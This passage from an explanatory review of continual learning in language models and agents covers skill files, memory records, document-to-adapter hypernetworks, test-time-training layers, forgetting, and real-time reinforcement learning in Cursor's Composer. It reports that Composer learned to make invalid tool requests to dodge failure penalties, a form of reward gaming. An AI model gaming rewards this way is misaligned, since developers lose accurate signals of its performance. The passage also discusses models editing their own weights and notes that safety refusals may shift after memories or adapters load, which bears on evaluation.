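| Records of earlier attempts | 48.2% on repeating them | 37.6% |

The skill files helped on repeated tasks and slightly hurt on new ones, as one would expect if they mostly contained fixes for particular tasks. But the records of earlier attempts helped on both. The agents' experience therefore contained information useful for new tasks, and much of that information was lost when a model condensed the experience into a procedure. The differences are small. Each combination attempted only 90 new tasks, so three points is about three tasks. The software also picked out records from the right family, so the agents did not have to work out which experience was relevant.

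A much larger gain can come from repeated tasks alone. *Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) kept one language model frozen and trained a second, smaller model to revise the frozen model's skill files. On 165 questions that require research and tool use, success rose from 6.1% with no skills to 41.8%. However, the second model revised the skill for each question after seeing earlier attempts at that question and whether they had succeeded. The initial skill files also came from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The result shows that good feedback helps a frozen model on a second try, but not that the skills would help with a different question.

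Written memory can help with new tasks if they are similar enough to earlier ones. When Mirtaheri and colleagues scored agents on each task before the agents could learn from it, record keeping alone raised success by about 20 points. Their agents worked within one software library or one database at a time, while *SkillEvolBench* deliberately changed the circumstances. Agents seem able to learn from their records within a narrow setting, but to carry much less of what they learn over to other settings.

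Another way to tell learning from repetition is to compare what an agent writes with what it was given. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a library of robot skills and asked them to write programs for tasks such as hanging up a tool or plugging in a USB-C cable. The agents then revised their programs over two rounds of feedback from a simulator. The researchers compared every line of each agent's first program with the library and counted a line as new if it matched nothing there.

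| Model | New lines in first program | Success before feedback | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (highest reasoning setting) | 24% | 45% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4–7% | 43% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 4–7% | 39% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4–7% | 38% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4–7% | 45% | 46% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models mostly rearrange the skills they receive, while stronger ones use them as a starting point. The success rates partly support this, because they come from object layouts that the agents had not practised on. But the agents were tested on the same five jobs, so the rates do not show that an agent could apply what it had learned to another job. Counting lines is also a crude measure, because it treats a copied line with one changed number as new and an original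 plan made entirely of library calls as old. Opus 5.5 wrote far more new code than Kimi K3 but gained only three points more, perhaps because it had less left to fix.

The study also shows how much an agent's learning depends on finding the cause of a failure. An agent that misjudges the cause will save the wrong lesson, however good its memory is. In the tool-hanging job, agents that were told only how the whole attempt had ended kept adjusting the final reach, and succeeded 7% of the time. The mistake came earlier, in estimating the position of the ring on a wrench. When the feedback listed the result of each skill, success rose to 90%.

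### Turning a document into weights

Instead of keeping a document to read again, a system can convert it into an adapter, the small set of extra weights that developers add to a frozen model. The usual kind is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). It changes a grid of weights *W* to

*W*′ = *W* + *αBA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid, *A* is a short, wide one, and *α* sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* contain only 8,000 each.

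Training an adapter for every document is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026, led by Sakana AI) instead trains a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs weights for another network, to produce the adapter directly. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights. It takes the activations that the frozen model computes while processing a document and outputs *A* and *B* for each layer in less than a second.

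To train it, the researchers had the frozen model answer questions with the document in its context. They then adjusted the hypernetwork so that the same model, with the adapter but without the document, would give the same answers. For a document *c*, a question *x* and an answer *y*, the hypernetwork *H* learns to reduce

KL( *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*<sub>*θ*+*H*(*c*)</sub>(*y* | *x*) )

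Here *θ* is the frozen weights, and KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The target is what the model can output about a document in its context, which may include inferences as well as the document's wording. This is a better target than the plain text because models fine-tuned on plain text are poor at reversing facts.

In one test, the document was filler text with a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" hidden in it. The hypernetwork had trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens, but with its adapters the model gave the right number almost every time for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens. The model can read only about 8,000 tokens directly. On questions about encyclopedia passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in view. On longer documents it reached about 86%, and generating the adapter took 0.2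 seconds. Ordinary training on 25 generated questions reached 75% and took nearly eight minutes.

The adapters lose more performance when a question needs calculation. On a test of counting and arithmetic over a passage, the adapted model reached about 66% of the score achieved with the passage in context. An adapter can therefore hold much of a document's content but be less convenient to reason with than the document itself.

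Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes this design unusually easy to test. But it removes only what came from the document. The ability to turn documents into weights remains in the hypernetwork, which gained it in earlier training. Similarly, most of MAML's performance came from its outer loop, though it seemed to come from the inner loop. A tester should also ask questions unrelated to the document while the adapter is in place, because Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork generates adapters as if every later question will be about the document.

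### A memory that trains while it reads

A transformer's cache is a growing list. For each token it stores a *key*, which the network compares with later queries, and a *value*, which the network retrieves in proportion to how well the key matches the query. The list keeps everything but gets slower to search as it grows. Older designs called recurrent networks compress what they read into a state of fixed size, which is fast but loses information.

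Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced the fixed-size state with a small model that trains as it reads. Its weights, *W*, are the memory. For each token *x*, the layer computes a key *θ*<sub>*K*</sub>*x* and a value *θ*<sub>*V*</sub>*x*, and measures how badly the small model *f* predicts the value from the key:

ℓ(*W*; *x*) = ‖*f*(*θ*<sub>*K*</sub>*x*; *W*) − *θ*<sub>*V*</sub>*x*‖²

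It then takes one step of gradient descent with step size *η*:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W*<sub>old</sub> − *η*∇ℓ(*W*<sub>old</sub>; *x*)

Finally, it computes a query *θ*<sub>*Q*</sub>*x* from the same token and outputs the updated model's prediction for that query. The key and the value both come from the input, so no person has to supply labels.

Suppose the small model is a single weight that multiplies the key, starting at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The first token has key 2 and value 6:

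1. The memory predicts 0 × 2 = 0, so the loss is (0 − 6)² = 36.
2. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 6) × 2 = −24.
3. The weight becomes 0 + 0.1 × 24 = 2.4.
4. The memory now predicts 2.4 × 2 = 4.8 for the same key, and the loss is down to 1.44.

The next token has key 1 and value 3. The memory already predicts 2.4, so the gradient is only −1.2 and the weight rises to 2.52. The worse the memory predicts a token, the more that token changes it.

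This is why Sun and colleagues describe the memory itself as a learner. It contains one number that is moving towards 3, the rule behind the pairs (2, 6) and (1, 3), rather than the pairs themselves. It gives 7.56 for the key 3, a key it was not trained on. In practice *W* is a grid of weights or a small two-layer network. Pretraining sets *θ*<sub>*K*</sub>, *θ*<sub>*V*</sub> and *θ*<sub>*Q*</sub>, which determine what is worth remembering, and these stay fixed during use. There are again two learners, a slow one that learned how to memorize during pretraining and a fast one that memorizes during use.

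Some models update weights as they read their input, using a loss separate from next-token prediction. In versions with up to 1.3 billion weights, their predictions kept improving as the context grew, while those of Mamba, a leading recurrent network, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) drops the separate loss and updates weights by predicting the next token of the input, as in pretraining. With 128,000 tokens of context, this method ran 2.7 times as fast as a transformer with full attention.

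In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) dispute the description of these layers as memorizing. They found behaviour that does not fit that description, and showed that a broad class of such layers can be rewritten as *linear attention*, which adds the product of each key and value to a running total. The first step of the example has this form, since the weight rose by 0.2 × 2 × 6 = 2.4, a constant times the key times the value. As with Domingos's formula, two descriptions can fit the same calculation, so the rewriting does not by itself show that the layer isn't learning. Its performance on new keys is better evidence of whether it learns. Clearing *W* has the same effect under either description.

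*Titans*, a design from Google Research, adds two features to this kind of memory. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, call the gradient "surprise" and let some of it carry over to later tokens:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = *η*<sub>*t*</sub>*S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>∇ℓ(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>; *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *S*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *M* is the memory's weights, *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the step size, and *η*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of the previous change that carries over. If that share is 0.2 in the example above, the second token changes the weight by 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.12 = 0.60 instead of 0.12, and the weight reaches 3. The memory carries surprise over because important details often follow a surprising event without being surprising themselves. The network sets *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> and *η*<sub>*t*</sub> for each token, so it can drop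 the carry-over when the subject changes. The second feature is a gradual decay of old contents, which makes room for new ones.

The full system combines this memory with attention over a short window and weights that stay fixed after pretraining. It found hidden facts in inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that outside researchers had trouble checking such results because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified.

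These memories change their weights, but they usually keep nothing between sessions because each new input starts from the same initial memory. For this reason, *ATLAS* (2025) uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training". A developer could save the memory's weights and load them in the next session, and a tester would then have to treat them like an adapter.

### Layers that change at different speeds

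In an ordinary transformer, the cache changes with every token and the weights never change after training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat these as two ends of a range and fill in the middle. They replace the layers that store most of a transformer's knowledge with a chain of blocks, each of which has its own update interval *C*. A block adds up its gradients over *C* tokens and then changes its weights *θ* all at once:

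*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ*<sub>old</sub> − Σ *η*<sub>*t*</sub>∇*L*(*θ*; *x*<sub>*t*</sub>), summed over the last *C* tokens

The weights don't change between updates. If one block updates every 16 tokens and another every 1,024, a text of 4,096 tokens updates the fast block 256 times and the slow block four times. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the slow block may still hold some of it. In some versions, the slow block also provides the fast block's starting weights, so the fast block can regain knowledge it had lost.

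The version determines what survives a session. In one version, a fast block returns to its starting weights at the end of its context, and only slower blocks keep anything. Clearing the conversation therefore doesn't fully reset the system, and a tester has to restore each block separately. Most training procedures also keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, which affects the next updates. A system that never stops training keeps this average, so restoring only the weights would leave a trace of earlier experience.

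The researchers define learning as acquiring useful memory, and count pretraining as in-context learning with an enormous context. This is consistent, but it uses the same name for a fact that lasts for one conversation and a skill that lasts for years, so it is more informative to know how often each is updated.

Google built a test model called Hope on this plan. IBM reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several recurrent networks. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's magazine that the results suggest spreading updates over several timescales can reduce forgetting, but that they do not solve it.

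### Why new training damages old skills

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks, and gradient descent on the new task adjusts them to reduce error on that task alone. Suppose the two-weight network has learned to add, with both weights at 1, and then trains on a new task where inputs 1 and 0 should give 2. The first weight rises to 2, and the network now gives 7 for 2 + 3.

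Researchers have three main kinds of remedy. They can mix old examples with the new ones, slow changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks (as DeepMind's *elastic weight consolidation* does), or add new weights and leave the old ones unchanged (as adapters do). Mixing would not help the two-weight network, because no pair of weights satisfies both tasks. A larger network can learn both if the input shows which task to perform.

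Sources disagree about how serious forgetting is for today's models. *Transformer* calls it as inevitable in large language models as in the small networks where researchers first saw it, and mentions some evidence that it gets worse with size. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining both reduce forgetting. It points out that developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

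Some of the apparent loss is recoverable. In several studies, the earlier layers still carried information about the old task, and retraining only the output layers restored much of the performance. So a lower test score after an update doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Networks can also have the reverse problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which earlier training makes later learning harder.

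### How far released models changed their weights in 2026

In January 2026, according to Transformer, the weights of leading models were frozen at release, and telling a chatbot it had done well did not change them. In November, Inc. Russia still described search, external databases and retraining by the developer as the ways to give a model information about recent events.

The released product with the fastest updates is Composer, the model in the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before releasing it. In one comparison, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied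 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer's weights do not change during a session, so a user's correction has no effect on them until the company trains and releases the next version. That version then applies what it learned for every user. Training can also teach the model the wrong thing. The company at first discarded training attempts in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Because discarded attempts received no penalty, the model learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

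Researchers have also let a model edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights received math practice problems, a workspace for writing code, and a copy of its weights to change. It could test each edit by running the edited copy up to 20 times, while its own weights stayed the same. It then submitted an edit or withdrew it.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that eight sessions produced three edits to the model's weights. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The three smaller models in the study either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment shows that a model can find useful changes to its own weights, but not yet that it can accumulate them.

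Fixed weights make a product predictable, which is one reason for caution about updating them after release. Goodhart told IBM that people trust a system that works the same way today as it did yesterday, whereas one that keeps learning could behave differently for different users and would be harder to secure.

### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

Many researchers think models can manage without changing their weights in use. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the economy and society even if they never learned continually. The results of *SkillEvolBench* give this side some support. If full records work better than summaries, agents should benefit from longer contexts, which can hold more of those records. Context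 windows have already grown to a million tokens or more.

Others consider the lack of lasting learning a basic limit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Byrnes argues that no amount of context can replace millions of weight updates that build on one another. Behrouz and colleagues compare current models to people with amnesia who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

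*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the largest gap is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, but they do not always learn a new field as efficiently as one would expect. The essay also suggests that cost and technical difficulty have often done more than weaknesses in the methods to hold back combinations of notes, retrieval and weight updates.

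The experiments with agents support a position between these. Notes and records clearly improve performance on repeated and closely related tasks, so an assistant that works on one company's software may need little else. But neither notes and records nor weight updates have yet produced the broad transfer that cumulative learning requires. The best self-made edit added less than seven points in the subject the model practised, and the two measures of user response that Cursor published for Composer improved by only about 2% and 3%. Either side could strengthen its case by giving two agents the same long experience, one with notes and one with weight updates, and testing both on increasingly distant tasks.

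### What an evaluation of fixed weights covers

Developers and outside testers usually evaluate a particular version of a model. If the system changes later, an evaluation of fixed weights still describes it only to the extent that its other components stay the same. In one condition of *SkillEvolBench*, agents had to add reference files or scripts every time they revised a skill. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 27.8% of new tasks with the resulting library and 35.6% without a library. The weights were identical in both cases, so testing the model without the library would have overstated the agent's performance with it.

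The same applies to safety tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a fresh conversation may respond differently after loading a skill file, a saved memory or an adapter that the testers never saw. Evaluators need to record these components along with the model version, and repeat the relevant tests when any of them changes. For a product like Composer, whose weights can change four times in a day, this is practical only if the tests run automatically before each release.
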